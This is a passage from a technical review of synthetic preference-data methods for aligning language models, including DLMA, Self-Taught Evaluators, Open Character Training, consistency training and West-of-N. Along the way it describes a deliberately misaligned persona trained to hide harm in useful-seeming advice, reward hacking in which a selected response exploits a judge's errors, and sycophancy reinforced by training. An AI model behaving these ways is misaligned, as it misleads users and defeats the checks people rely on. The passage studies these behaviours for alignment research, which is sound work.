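For responses the 7B model wrote, its probabilities were more accurate than the 70B model's verdicts. Part of that accuracy may come from the prompts that generated the pairs, since most scores were positive and so confirmed the original label. But GPT-4 also preferred $y_+$ more often when the score was higher, in 35% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with scores between 0 and 10 and 80% of those with scores above 30. A similar trend appeared when both responses came from the same plain prompt.

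On text from other sources, the score's accuracy was close to chance, so a team can't use it to clean up a public preference dataset. Liu and colleagues suggest that such responses differ in many ways besides the attribute, and that the probabilities reflect all those differences.

DLMA beat RLCD in all six comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge and 2,000 test prompts from each dataset:

| Test prompts | 7B: DLMA wins / RLCD wins | 13B: DLMA wins / RLCD wins |
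|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 43% / 25% | 43% / 24% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 41% / 27% | 49% / 20% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 39% / 21% | 41% / 20% |

The rest were ties, but the published figures for the 13B harmlessness comparison add up to only 90%, so at least one of them is wrong.

The score probably explains only part of this lead. Liu and colleagues changed one component of DLMA at a time and compared each version with the full 7B method on PKU-SafeRLHF. The version without the score won 17% of comparisons and lost 30%, with 53% ties. The version with PPO in place of DPO won 15% and lost 42%, and the version that generated both responses from the same prompt won 24% and lost 53%. RLCD also uses PPO, and it trailed DLMA by less than DLMA's PPO version did, so replacing PPO with DPO could account for much of the lead.

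The ranking of DPO and PPO reversed on PKU-SafeRLHF's human labels, so DPO isn't the better algorithm for every set of pairs. DLMA beat a DPO policy trained on those labels by 45% to 34%, but it beat a PPO policy by only 40% to 38%. These results are from 2024 and used Llama 2, and Liu and colleagues caution that a larger model might make RLAIF more competitive.

*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with DLMA, applies the same subtraction to reasoning. A model scores each token of its own solution twice, once with a correct reference solution in the prompt and once with a wrong one. The difference between the two log probabilities adjusts the strength of a reinforcement learning update at that token. The method builds no preference pairs, but it provides a measurement that RLCD lacked. When the prompt contained only a correct solution, its influence was mostly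 on style. The average shift in log probability was 0.263 for style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols.

Pan and colleagues present the wrong solution in exactly the same template as the right one, and even label its answer as correct, so that much of the stylistic shift cancels out. RLCD's rule that the two prompts should look alike has the same purpose.

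### Self-Taught Evaluators: a good answer to a different question

A negative prompt can ask for a good response to a different instruction. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) starts with an ordinary response to a user's instruction, which becomes the chosen response. The model then writes a related instruction with a different meaning and answers it as well as it can. If the user asked for the fastest train between two cities, the altered instruction might ask for the cheapest. The model's answer to the altered instruction becomes the rejected response to the original one.

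Wang and colleagues at Meta also tried asking directly for a bad response. They tested both methods on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses. The model scored 75.4 before training. After one round, it scored 83.8 with altered instructions and 80.7 with direct requests for bad responses. A deliberately bad response probably has obvious flaws that make the comparison easy, whereas to reject a good answer to the wrong question, the judge has to check it against the instruction.

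The pairs train a judge, a language model that reasons in words before it gives a verdict. Wang and colleagues took 20,582 reasoning prompts from real user conversations and had a Mixtral model write both responses. They sampled 15 judgments for each pair and kept one whose verdict matched the constructed label, or discarded the pair if none matched. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these judgments and used the improved judge to generate judgments for the next round. Each round of fine-tuning started again from the original Llama model.

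This filter is a weak check on the labels. If a judge agrees with a wrong label only one time in five, the chance that at least one of 15 independent judgments matches the label is still about 96%. The filter mostly removes pairs where the judge almost never agrees with the label, and those may include correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for the judge.

Five rounds raised the overall RewardBench score by 12.9 points:

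| Test questions | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| Easier chat | 97.6 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Hard chat | 58.9 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 81.0 |

A majority vote over 32 judgments raised the best score slightly, to 88.7. About two thirds of the total gain came in the first round. All the training prompts came from the reasoning category, but the reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points. Nearly all the improvement was on hard chat questions and safety.

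Scores on other benchmarks rose less. Agreement with human judgments on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on the validation set of HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset, rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. A judge trained for one round on HelpSteer2's 10,000 human annotations scored 85.6 on RewardBench, higher than the judge from the first synthetic round, but further rounds raised its score only to 87.0.

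Wang and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy but didn't train a policy with it. In the RLCD experiments, a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the final policy, so the RewardBench gain doesn't establish how useful this judge would be for training. Their method also needs a capable starting model, and they tested it only at 70 billion parameters.

### Open Character Training: a description on one side only

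AI companies use the term character training for shaping an assistant's personality and apparent values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open implementation in *Open Character Training* (2025), and its first stage uses preference pairs. They wrote a description, which they call a constitution, of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas. The personas include a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately misaligned one that hides harm in apparently useful advice. The humorous persona's constitution, for example, includes a statement that it isn't afraid to tease people gently.

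A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of user prompts in character. Maiya and colleagues also write the opening of the teacher's reasoning, so that it starts by considering how to express the traits. The student model answers the same prompts without the constitution. The teacher's answer becomes the chosen response and the student's becomes the rejected one. The training data omits both the constitution and the reasoning. Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on these pairs with DPO, adding a small term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

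In the second stage, Maiya and colleagues fine-tune the student on 10,000 reflections it has written about its own character and 2,000 conversations it has held with a copy of itself. This stage uses no response pairs. Training on the reflections is a form of context distillation, with the constitution as the context.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its character or drops it as easily as a role by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts. Some told the model to stop role-playing, and one asked for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A separate classifier then tried to identify which of eleven personas had produced each response. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, was robust on Llama and Gemma but poor on Qwen. The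 fine-tuned models had the highest average scores, and the two-stage version did better than DPO alone.

In another test, the original model answered first in its usual style, the user asked to hear more, and the trained model wrote the next reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when every classification is correct:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
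|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the pairs | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then the model's own reflections and conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The preference pairs established the character, but one out-of-character reply often disrupted it, especially with Qwen. Both tests measure whether a persona is recognisable, but a recognisable persona isn't always desirable. For example, a sarcastic model that still scores well after a user has asked for a neutral tone has ignored a reasonable request.

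Maiya and colleagues also ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas and found that the training caused notable losses only for the misaligned one. With that persona, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, perhaps because the persona's constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. Their figures also show a smaller loss for the benign personas on TruthfulQA, where Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one, with standard errors of only about 1.2 points.

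### What the choice of prompts and models changes

The methods differ from RLCD in which side receives the extra prompt, how they check the label, how many models write the responses, and what they train:

| Method | Side with an added prompt | Check on the label | Models writing the responses | What the pairs train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | Both | None | One | Reward model |
| DLMA | Both | Score from the model's own probabilities | One | Policy |
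| Self-Taught Evaluators | Rejected | At least one of 15 verdicts must agree | One | Judge |
| Open Character Training | Chosen | None | Two | Policy |

Using different models to write the chosen and rejected responses makes it harder to tell what the policy has learned. In Open Character Training, the two responses differ in character, but also in every other way that GLM 4.5 Air differs from the student. Maiya and colleagues measured which of about 150 traits each student tended to adopt. The average rank correlation between the three students rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, which they interpret as convergence on the same persona. But all three students learned from the same teacher, so some of the convergence may reflect that model's habits.

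For safety training, more direct evidence favours using a single model. *More is Less* (2025) built preference data from 10,000 safety prompts and trained policies with DPO. Attacks succeeded least often against models trained on their own responses, ranked by a reward model. Every method that mixed in responses from other models did worse, including those that paired a stronger model's answer with the model's own. The experiment didn't use opposed prompts, so it doesn't show how to prompt for the responses.

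A developer can still get a better chosen response without using another model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with the model's own refusals under a system prompt as chosen responses for safety pairs. The developers adopted the model's own refusals and trained the policy on them with DPO. This is close to Open Character Training's recipe, except that the same model is both teacher and student.

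Some methods still prompt for both responses in a pair. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) started from ten seed examples and had one model write 16,020 sets, each with an instruction, a safe answer and a toxic answer.

The contrast can also come from text added to the user's prompt, such as a jailbreak (text meant to get around the model's safety training) wrapped around a harmful request, or a hint about which answer the user wants to hear. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) includes a DPO baseline in which the chosen response is the model's answer to the prompt without this text and the rejected response is its answer to the prompt with it. Unlike RLCD, this baseline keeps the added text in the training prompt, because the goal is for the model to give its ordinary answer even when that text is present.

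The approach is a form of consistency training, which trains a model to behave similarly across related prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) lists earlier uses against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), jailbreaks and drift away from a persona. A clean prompt gives a good chosen response only if the model already behaves well on it. If the model has the same fault with and without the wrapping, both responses show the fault, and training on the pair can't correct it.

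Consistency training can strengthen a fault. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the same methods reliably reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy. The paper links this difference to how uniform each behaviour was. On identical prompts, the labels that an 8B and a 70B model produced during consistency training diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The training reinforced sycophancy, the more uniform behaviour. The paper recommends a new safety evaluation after any consistency training.

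## West-of-N: the best and worst of a sampled pool

West-of-N keeps the prompt unchanged and relies on chance differences in quality among many samples from one policy, whereas RLCD and its successors change the prompt to get responses of different quality. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". Pace and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zürich, presented the method at a workshop at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They mention that two other groups were using the same selection method for DPO at the time.

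West-of-N needs existing preference pairs to train the model that picks the best and worst responses. These pairs can come from people or from a synthetic method such as RLCD or RLAIF.

### The algorithm

The inputs are a policy $\pi$, a set of preference pairs $\mathcal{D}_L$ and a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}_U$ without labelled responses. Pace and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a base preference model on $\mathcal{D}_L$. Given a prompt and two responses, it estimates the probability $P_\theta(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ that the first is better.
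2. Sample $N$ responses from the policy for each prompt in $\mathcal{D}_U$.
3. Make a preference pair from the two responses on which the base model is most confident:

$$(y_+, y_-) = \underset{y_i,\,y_j}{\arg\max}\; P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$$

4. Optionally, drop pairs with low confidence, or with responses that are improbable under the policy.
5. Train a new reward model on the old and new pairs together.

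If the base model scores one response at a time, the most confident pair in step 3 is the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses, because the Bradley-Terry probability rises with the difference between two scores.

Pace and colleagues mostly use a pairwise base model, which takes both responses as input and outputs "A" or "B". Such a model doesn't have to fit all its preferences onto a single scale, and it is usually more accurate. On summaries of Reddit posts, their pairwise model agreed with human labels 72.5% of the time, compared with 70.9% for a pointwise model trained on the same pairs. The final reward model still has to be pointwise, because PPO needs a score for each response.

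A pairwise model gives no scores to sort by, and comparing every pair in a pool of 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons. Pace and colleagues run a tournament instead. The base model compares the responses in 32 random pairs, then compares winners with winners until one response has won every time, and losers with losers until one has lost every time. This takes 32 + 31 + 31 = 94 comparisons. The tournament can miss the best or worst response, because a single wrong comparison eliminates it from contention.

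### A form of self-training

In self-training, a teacher model learns from a small labelled dataset and then assigns labels, called pseudo-labels, to a larger unlabelled one. A student model learns from both datasets. The technique dates from the 1960s and has worked well in image recognition and machine translation.

In the simplest form of self-training for reward models, a teacher model picks the better of two responses sampled for the same prompt. Pace and colleagues describe RLAIF as a special case that starts with no labelled pairs and uses a prompted language model as the teacher.

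The teacher's labels add no information about human preferences beyond what is already in the teacher. The student can gain from seeing a wider range of responses, but it also learns the teacher's mistakes. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) describes the general risk that wrong pseudo-labels mislead the student and the errors accumulate. Many methods therefore keep only high-confidence labels. West-of-N goes further and searches each pool for the pair whose label has the highest confidence.

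A larger pool makes that pair easier to judge because the two responses differ more in quality. If the ranking is accurate, the best of $N$ samples is on average better than a fraction $N/(N+1)$ of the policy's responses, and the worst is better than $1/(N+1)$ of them. The average gap between best and worst is 33 percentile points with two random samples, 88 with 16, and 97 with 64.

### The accuracy theorem

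Pace and colleagues support the method with a short theorem. Let $P^*$ be the true probability that one response is preferable to another, and suppose the base model's estimate is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, for any prompt and any two responses:

$$\big|P_\theta(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) - P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big| \le \epsilon$$

Then the label on a West-of-N pair is correct with a probability of at least $1 - 2\epsilon$.

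To prove this, compare the selected pair $(y_+, y_-)$ with any other pair $(y_1, y_2)$ from the pool:

$$P^*(y_+ \succ y_-) \;\ge\; P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_-) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(y_1 \succ y_2) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P^*(y_1 \succ y_2) - 2\epsilon$$

The outer steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because West-of-N chose the pair with the highest $P_\theta$. If, as $N$ grows, the pool comes to include responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ where $y_1$ is certainly better, so that $P^*(y_1 \succ y_2) = 1$, the right-hand side becomes $1 - 2\epsilon$.

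This last assumption is strong because, under the Bradley-Terry model, no preference between two responses with finite scores is certain. For some prompts, even the best and worst samples are nearly the same. If the clearest pair in the pool has a true preference probability of 0.9, the guarantee is only $0.9 - 2\epsilon$.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as $\epsilon$ grows, from 90% correct labels at $\epsilon = 0.05$ to 50%, the same as random guessing, at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

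A more serious problem is that the limit has to hold for every pair, including the rare pairs on which the base model is badly wrong. Suppose a model's error is 0.02 on 99% of pairs and 0.6 on the other 1%. Its average error is below 0.03, but the theorem's $\epsilon$ is 0.6, which makes the guarantee worthless. Among the 2,016 pairs in a pool of 64, about 20 would have the large error. West-of-N selects the pair with the highest estimate, so even when the average error is low, it is especially likely to select a pair whose estimate is 0.98 when the true value is 0.38.

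A developer also cannot get $\epsilon$ from a test score. An accuracy of 72.5% on human labels measures how often the model and the labeller agree, and some of the disagreement arises because labellers disagree with each other. The theorem requires the largest gap between two probabilities, one of which nobody observes.

The first inequality in the proof is more useful in practice because it applies even when the base model isn't certain which response is better. It guarantees that the probability of a correct label is at least the base model's confidence minus $\epsilon$. A pair with a confidence of 0.98 therefore has a stronger guarantee than one with 0.8, which is a reason to filter by confidence.

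### What the selection adds

Pace and colleagues tested West-of-N on three datasets: TL;DR (Reddit posts with summaries), Anthropic HH (conversations rated for helpfulness or harmlessness), and UltraFeedback (general instructions). They used T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, and Gemma 2B, both small or old by current standards. The results below are for T5-XXL.

West-of-N trains the base model on half of the human pairs and takes its prompts from the other half, ignoring the human labels there. For each prompt, it samples a pool of 64 responses from the policy after supervised fine-tuning. It then trains the final reward model on equal numbers of human and West-of-N pairs. For TL;DR, which has 64,000 human pairs, this requires sampling about two million summaries to get about 32,000 new pairs.

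West-of-N measures each reward model in two main ways. Accuracy is the model's agreement with held-out human labels. The best-of-64 win rate is how often the response the model picks from a pool of 64 beats a single ordinary sample. The judge is either GPT-4 or an "Autorater", a small preference model trained on separate human labels.

An experiment on TL;DR compares West-of-N with simpler ways of choosing the pair, using the Autorater as judge:

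| Pairs added to the human data | Accuracy | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plain self-training | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| West-of-N | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training slightly hurt results overall, so having the teacher label additional responses isn't enough. Pairing the best response with a random one from the pool improved the win rate but lowered accuracy. A random response is sometimes almost as good as the best, which makes the label on such a pair unreliable. Only pairing the best response with the worst improved both win rate and accuracy.

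Elsewhere in the paper, Pace and colleagues give the base model's win rate as 86.1% instead of 85.2%, so small differences in these figures mean little. West-of-N's lead of four to five points is much larger than this discrepancy.

The West-of-N reward model reached 72.5% accuracy, the same as its pairwise teacher. Some of the gain over the 70.9% baseline may come from transferring the teacher's accuracy to a pointwise model. Pace and colleagues did find that a pairwise teacher gives larger gains than a pointwise one.

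### Comparison with human data, RLAIF and RLCD

The next table compares West-of-N with collecting more human labels. It shows the results of adding different kinds of pairs to the same half of TL;DR's human data. "After PPO" is the win rate of the trained policy against the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Pairs added | Accuracy | Best-of-64, Autorater | After PPO, Autorater | Best-of-64, GPT-4 | After PPO, GPT-4 |
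|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 | 82.2 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| RLAIF | 71.1 | 88.3 | 81.2 | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| RLCD | 68.8 | 86.8 | 78.2 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| The other half of the human pairs | 71.6 | 89.7 | 83.2 | 73.7 | 70.6 |
| West-of-N | 72.5 | 90.4 | 85.1 | 75.0 | 70.9 |

West-of-N came first in every column, but the final policies differed little when GPT-4 judged them. The West-of-N policy had a win rate of 70.9% and the baseline 69.2%. With about 1,000 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

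Pace and colleagues put the accuracy gain from West-of-N at up to about 2.2%, and contrast it with the gain of about 1% that a 2020 summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues reported for doubling the human data. The direct comparison in their own experiments is closer. On TL;DR, West-of-N added 1.6 points and the extra human data 0.7. On Anthropic HH, the two were about level:

| Pairs added | Helpful: accuracy | Helpful: best-of-64, GPT-4 | Harmless: accuracy | Harmless: best-of-64, GPT-4 |
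|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 77.5 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| RLAIF | 66.1 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| RLCD | 65.6 | 77.1 | 72.1 | 73.3 |
| The other half of the human pairs | 66.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 82.7 |
| West-of-N | 66.7 | 80.9 | 72.3 | 81.8 |

West-of-N's win rate improved much less when judged by the Autorater than by GPT-4. The Autorater win rate rose from 73.4% to 73.8% on helpfulness and from 70.1% to 73.3% on harmlessness.

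The extra human pairs were at a disadvantage because they compare responses from other models, whereas West-of-N's responses come from the policy that the reward model will later score. These results therefore don't show that the teacher's labels are as good as human ones. Testing that would require human labels on pairs sampled from the policy, and the comparison has none.

The other two synthetic methods had the same disadvantage. RLAIF normally labels samples from the policy, but in this experiment PaLM 2 Bison, a Google model, relabelled the response pairs already in the human datasets. For RLCD on TL;DR, PaLM 2 Bison wrote the summaries from prompts with opposed adjectives, such as "coherent" and "incoherent", because the T5 policy couldn't follow such instructions. For RLCD on Anthropic HH, Pace and colleagues reused the original LLaMA data. Only West-of-N used the policy's own responses,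 so its lead may come as much from where the responses came from as from how they were chosen and labelled.

Shen and colleagues, who used PaLM 2-L to write the responses for every method, got the opposite ranking. RLCD beat West-of-N by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy in every combination of reward model and dataset, whether the synthetic pairs were used alone or mixed with human pairs. Adding West-of-N pairs to human data lowered accuracy in at least seven of the twelve combinations. The researchers were promoting a third method, so they had no obvious stake in which of these two did better. However, they tested on pairs from existing datasets, which removes any benefit from on-policy data. West-of-N seems to lose its advantage over RLCD under those conditions.

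The starting data affects the result too. On TL;DR, Pace and colleagues also ran West-of-N on top of purely synthetic pairs:

| Starting pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Best-of-64 before | Best-of-64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 60.3 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| RLAIF | 68.6 | 69.9 | 83.0 | 86.2 |
| Half of the human data | 70.9 | 72.5 | 86.1 | 90.4 |

West-of-N helped more when the base model was better, so a team can't expect it to make up for a weak starting dataset. However, RLAIF followed by West-of-N used no human comparisons and reached about the same win rate as the human data without West-of-N. GPT-4 slightly preferred the RLAIF version's choices (74.8% against 72.8%), although it may be biased towards the choices of another AI labeller.

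### Label quality and on-policy responses

Pace and colleagues attribute the gains to more accurate labels and to responses from the right distribution. They tested both explanations by varying the pool size and filtering the pairs.

With a pool of two, West-of-N is the same as plain self-training, and it made the reward model worse. As $N$ grew, the reward model overtook the baseline and kept improving up to $N = 64$. The labels also improved, and GPT-4 agreed with those from larger pools far more often than with even the human labels that annotators were confident in. This is unsurprising because the human pairs include many close calls, which West-of-N avoids.

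As $N$ increased, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less typical of the policy, with lower average probability under it. At $N = 64$, their average probability was still well above that of the responses in the human dataset. The chosen responses were more probable than the rejected ones, which suggests that fine-tuning had already moved the policy towards what people prefer. Pace and colleagues reason that a perfectly aligned policy would give the best response the highest probability, so the probability of the chosen response would rise with $N$.

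The two optional filters correspond to the two causes. The confidence filter keeps only pairs with $P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x)$ above some quantile, and it improved both accuracy and the best-of-64 choices. The likelihood filter drops pairs in which either response is improbable under the policy. It did less for accuracy on human pairs but helped the reward model pick better responses from the policy's own samples. Pace and colleagues chose both thresholds using validation data.

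Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering human pairs by confidence made reward models worse. Pace and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Filtering a human dataset leaves fewer pairs, while a synthetic method can generate more. Also, when two responses are close in quality, a human label is still evidence about human preferences, whereas a teacher's label may only be a guess.

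### Reward hacking and a second round

The highest-scoring response in a large pool may be one that exploits an error in the base model, such as a summary that sounds confident but is false. This is a form of reward hacking, and it becomes more likely as $N$ grows. Pace and colleagues expected it to lower label accuracy and the quality of the final reward model, but they saw no such fall up to $N = 64$, the largest pool they considered practical. In case the problem does appear, they propose using several base models and discarding pairs on which the models disagree.

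Label accuracy is a weak test for reward hacking. A label is correct as long as the chosen response is better than the one picked as the worst of the 64, even if the base model overrates the chosen response and the pool contains better ones. Only severe hacking would reverse the order. The final reward model's win rate is stronger evidence, because that model has to pick good responses from 64 samples itself.

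Pace and colleagues also ran the method twice. After training a policy with the first West-of-N reward model, they sampled new pools from that policy and used the first reward model to select new pairs. They kept equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-64, Autorater | Best-of-64, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human data | 70.9 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| After one round | 72.5 | 90.4 | 75.0 |
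| After two rounds | 71.5 | 91.2 | 80.8 |

The second round lost most of the accuracy gained in the first, but both judges preferred the responses that the resulting model picked. Pace and colleagues explain that the human test pairs come from other models, while the second round fits the reward model to high-quality responses from the current policy, as reinforcement learning requires. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because it was almost six points when GPT-4 judged the responses and less than one when the Autorater did. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the teacher's errors build up.

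### Later tests with newer models

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) examined the choice of $N$ when the labels contain no errors. In this setting, a larger pool has two opposing effects on the reward model.

Pairing the best and worst responses widens the reward margin. Pukdee and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the two responses come from separate pools. In the reward that fits such data best, the gap between any two responses grows roughly in proportion to $N$. For a response that beats 75% of the policy's samples and another that beats 25%, each increase of one in $N$ adds about 2.2 to the gap. A gap of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. With a wider gap, small errors in the learned scores are less likely to put two responses in the wrong order.

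As $N$ grows, the dataset compares fewer kinds of responses. Almost every pair matches a response from the very top with one from the very bottom, so the reward model gets little evidence about the middle. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with what they call connectivity, which is low when the training pairs provide little information about the differences that matter at test time. Connectivity fell as $N$ grew in their experiments, but their theory doesn't prove this decline for pairs of best and worst responses, because its upper bound on connectivity doesn't shrink as $N$ increases.

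Pukdee and colleagues tested the trade-off on UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as a stand-in for true preferences. Large pools helped most when there were few pairs. About 2,000 pairs from pools of 16 gave the same accuracy as about 8,000 pairs from pools of 2, but required twice as many generated responses. With enough pairs, pool size made little difference. In a synthetic experiment that paired the best response with an independent sample, a pool of 2 eventually beat a pool of 8 by up to ten percentage points. They recommend large pools when labels are scarce and small ones when labels are easy to obtain.

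This advice seems to conflict with Pace and colleagues' results. They had tens of thousands of pairs and cheap labels, yet pools of 2 did harm and pools of 64 worked best. Label quality probably explains the difference. Pukdee and colleagues' judge is right by definition, while Pace and colleagues' teacher often erred on close pairs, which a large pool let it avoid. The results for random rejected responses fit this explanation. Pairing the best response with a random one instead of the worst worked about as well when labels were perfect and data was plentiful, but lowered accuracy by three points when the teacher was imperfect. If this explanation is right, the case for large pools weakens as judges improve. The 2026 experiments also don't address the risk of a judge being hacked, because a judge that makes no errors can't be hacked.

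The quality of the responses in the pool also matters. Pukdee and colleagues altered the mix of responses before drawing pools of 4, again pairing the best with a random one. For safety data, including more low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, and including more high-scoring ones hurt substantially. For school mathematics, too many high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy. They explain that a reward model learns best to separate two responses when many others fall between them in quality. On-policy sampling could therefore become less informative as the policy improves and its poor responses disappear. This may partly explain why Pace and colleagues' second round lost accuracy on human pairs.

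*GRAM-R²* (2025) also applies self-training to reward models, using unlabelled data to train them to reason before giving a verdict. It presents its method as the first use of self-training for reward models, although West-of-N came more than a year earlier.

Two methods try to prevent early mistakes from persisting. *PerSPL* (2026), which models the preferences of individual users, starts with only labelled pairs, then alternates between training the reward model and relabelling the rest of the data. It resets the reward model to random weights before each round and uses only labelled pairs to calibrate the scores. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines the model's current verdict on a pair with the average of its verdicts from earlier rounds, partly to reduce reward hacking. Averaging should help with verdicts that change between rounds, but it can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

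## How often the labels are right: one model for both methods

A simplified model from an appendix by Yang and colleagues can describe label errors in both RLCD, which takes its labels from the prompts, and West-of-N, which takes them from a judge. Each response has a true quality $A$, a single number, and the response with the higher $A$ is better. The qualities of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A judge observes $A + e$, where $e$ is an independent normal error that also has a standard deviation of 1, and prefers the response with the higher total. Yang and colleagues made the two standard deviations equal because the same LLaMA model writes and judges the responses, although they suspected that a small judge's errors are larger.

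### A judge and two ordinary samples

Let $D = A_1 - A_2$ be the true gap between two responses and $E = e_1 - e_2$ the gap between the judge's errors. Both have mean 0 and variance 2, so the point $(D, E)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. If the first response is better, the point lies in the half of the plane where $D > 0$. The judge picks the wrong response when $D + E < 0$, which covers a 45-degree wedge of that 180-degree half. The label is therefore wrong 25% of the time and right 75%.

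The same picture works for a better or worse judge. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the wedge has an angle of $\arctan s$ and the accuracy is $1 - \arctan(s)/\pi$.

The judge is much less accurate on close pairs. When the true gap is $t$, it is right with probability $\Phi(t/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 11% of all pairs have true qualities that differ by at most 0.2. Their average gap is about 0.1, so the judge is right with probability $\Phi(0.07) \approx 0.528$, barely better than chance. Yang and colleagues got the same figure from a simulation of 100 million pairs.

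### Opposed prompts

In RLCD the two prompts shift the average quality. If the averages differ by $d$, the true gap between the chosen and rejected responses is normal with mean $d$ and variance 2, and the label is right whenever the gap is positive:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This gives 50% at $d = 0$, 76% at $d = 1$ and 98% at $d = 3$. No judge is involved, so errors come only from the spread of the responses.

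The labels on close pairs are slightly better than chance, even though nobody looked at the responses. A gap of $+t$ is $e^{dt}$ times as likely as a gap of $-t$, so a pair with a gap of size $t$ has the right label with probability $\sigma(dt)$. At $d = 3$ and $t = 0.1$ this is 0.574, which matches Yang and colleagues' simulated accuracy on pairs within 0.2 of each other. They present this as a surprising advantage over the judge's accuracy of 0.528.

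Opposed prompts label pairs more accurately than the judge only when the contrast is strong. Setting the two accuracies equal, which the appendix doesn't do, shows that they overtake the judge at $d \approx 0.95$ on all pairs and at $d \approx 1.13$ on close pairs.

### The best and worst of a pool

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Pace and colleagues applied this model to best-versus-worst selection, but it takes only one more step. The judge's score $S = A + e$ has variance 2, half from quality and half from error. So if a response scores $S$, its quality is normal with mean $S/2$ and variance $1/2$. For two responses whose scores differ by $G$, the true gap has mean $G/2$ and variance 1, and the label is right with probability $\Phi(G/2)$. In a pool of $N$, the best and worst differ by $G = \sqrt{2}\,R_N$, where $R_N$ is the range of $N$ standard normal draws. Averaging over the possible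 ranges gives

$$P(\text{correct}) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{R_N}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

With $N = 2$ this is 75% again. Numerical integration gives about 92% at $N = 5$, nearly 99% at $N = 16$ and 99.9% at $N = 64$. The labels become more accurate because selection leaves out most of the pairs that the judge would have got wrong, not because the judge improves.

In this model, a pool of five responses gives the same accuracy as contrastive prompts with $d = 2$. The model also suggests that the West-of-N theorem's worst-case guarantee is pessimistic, because independent normal errors rarely produce the worst case.

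### What the measurements imply

Yang and colleagues measured label accuracy by checking the generated pairs against their held-out reward model of human preferences. The first two columns of figures below are their results. The last two give the prompt separation $d$ at which the Gaussian model reproduces RLCD's accuracy. The first of these is calculated as if the held-out model were always right, and the second as if its errors were as large as those of the judge in the Gaussian model.

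| Task and generator | RLAIF labels right | RLCD labels right | Implied $d$, perfect checker | Implied $d$, noisy checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1.29 |

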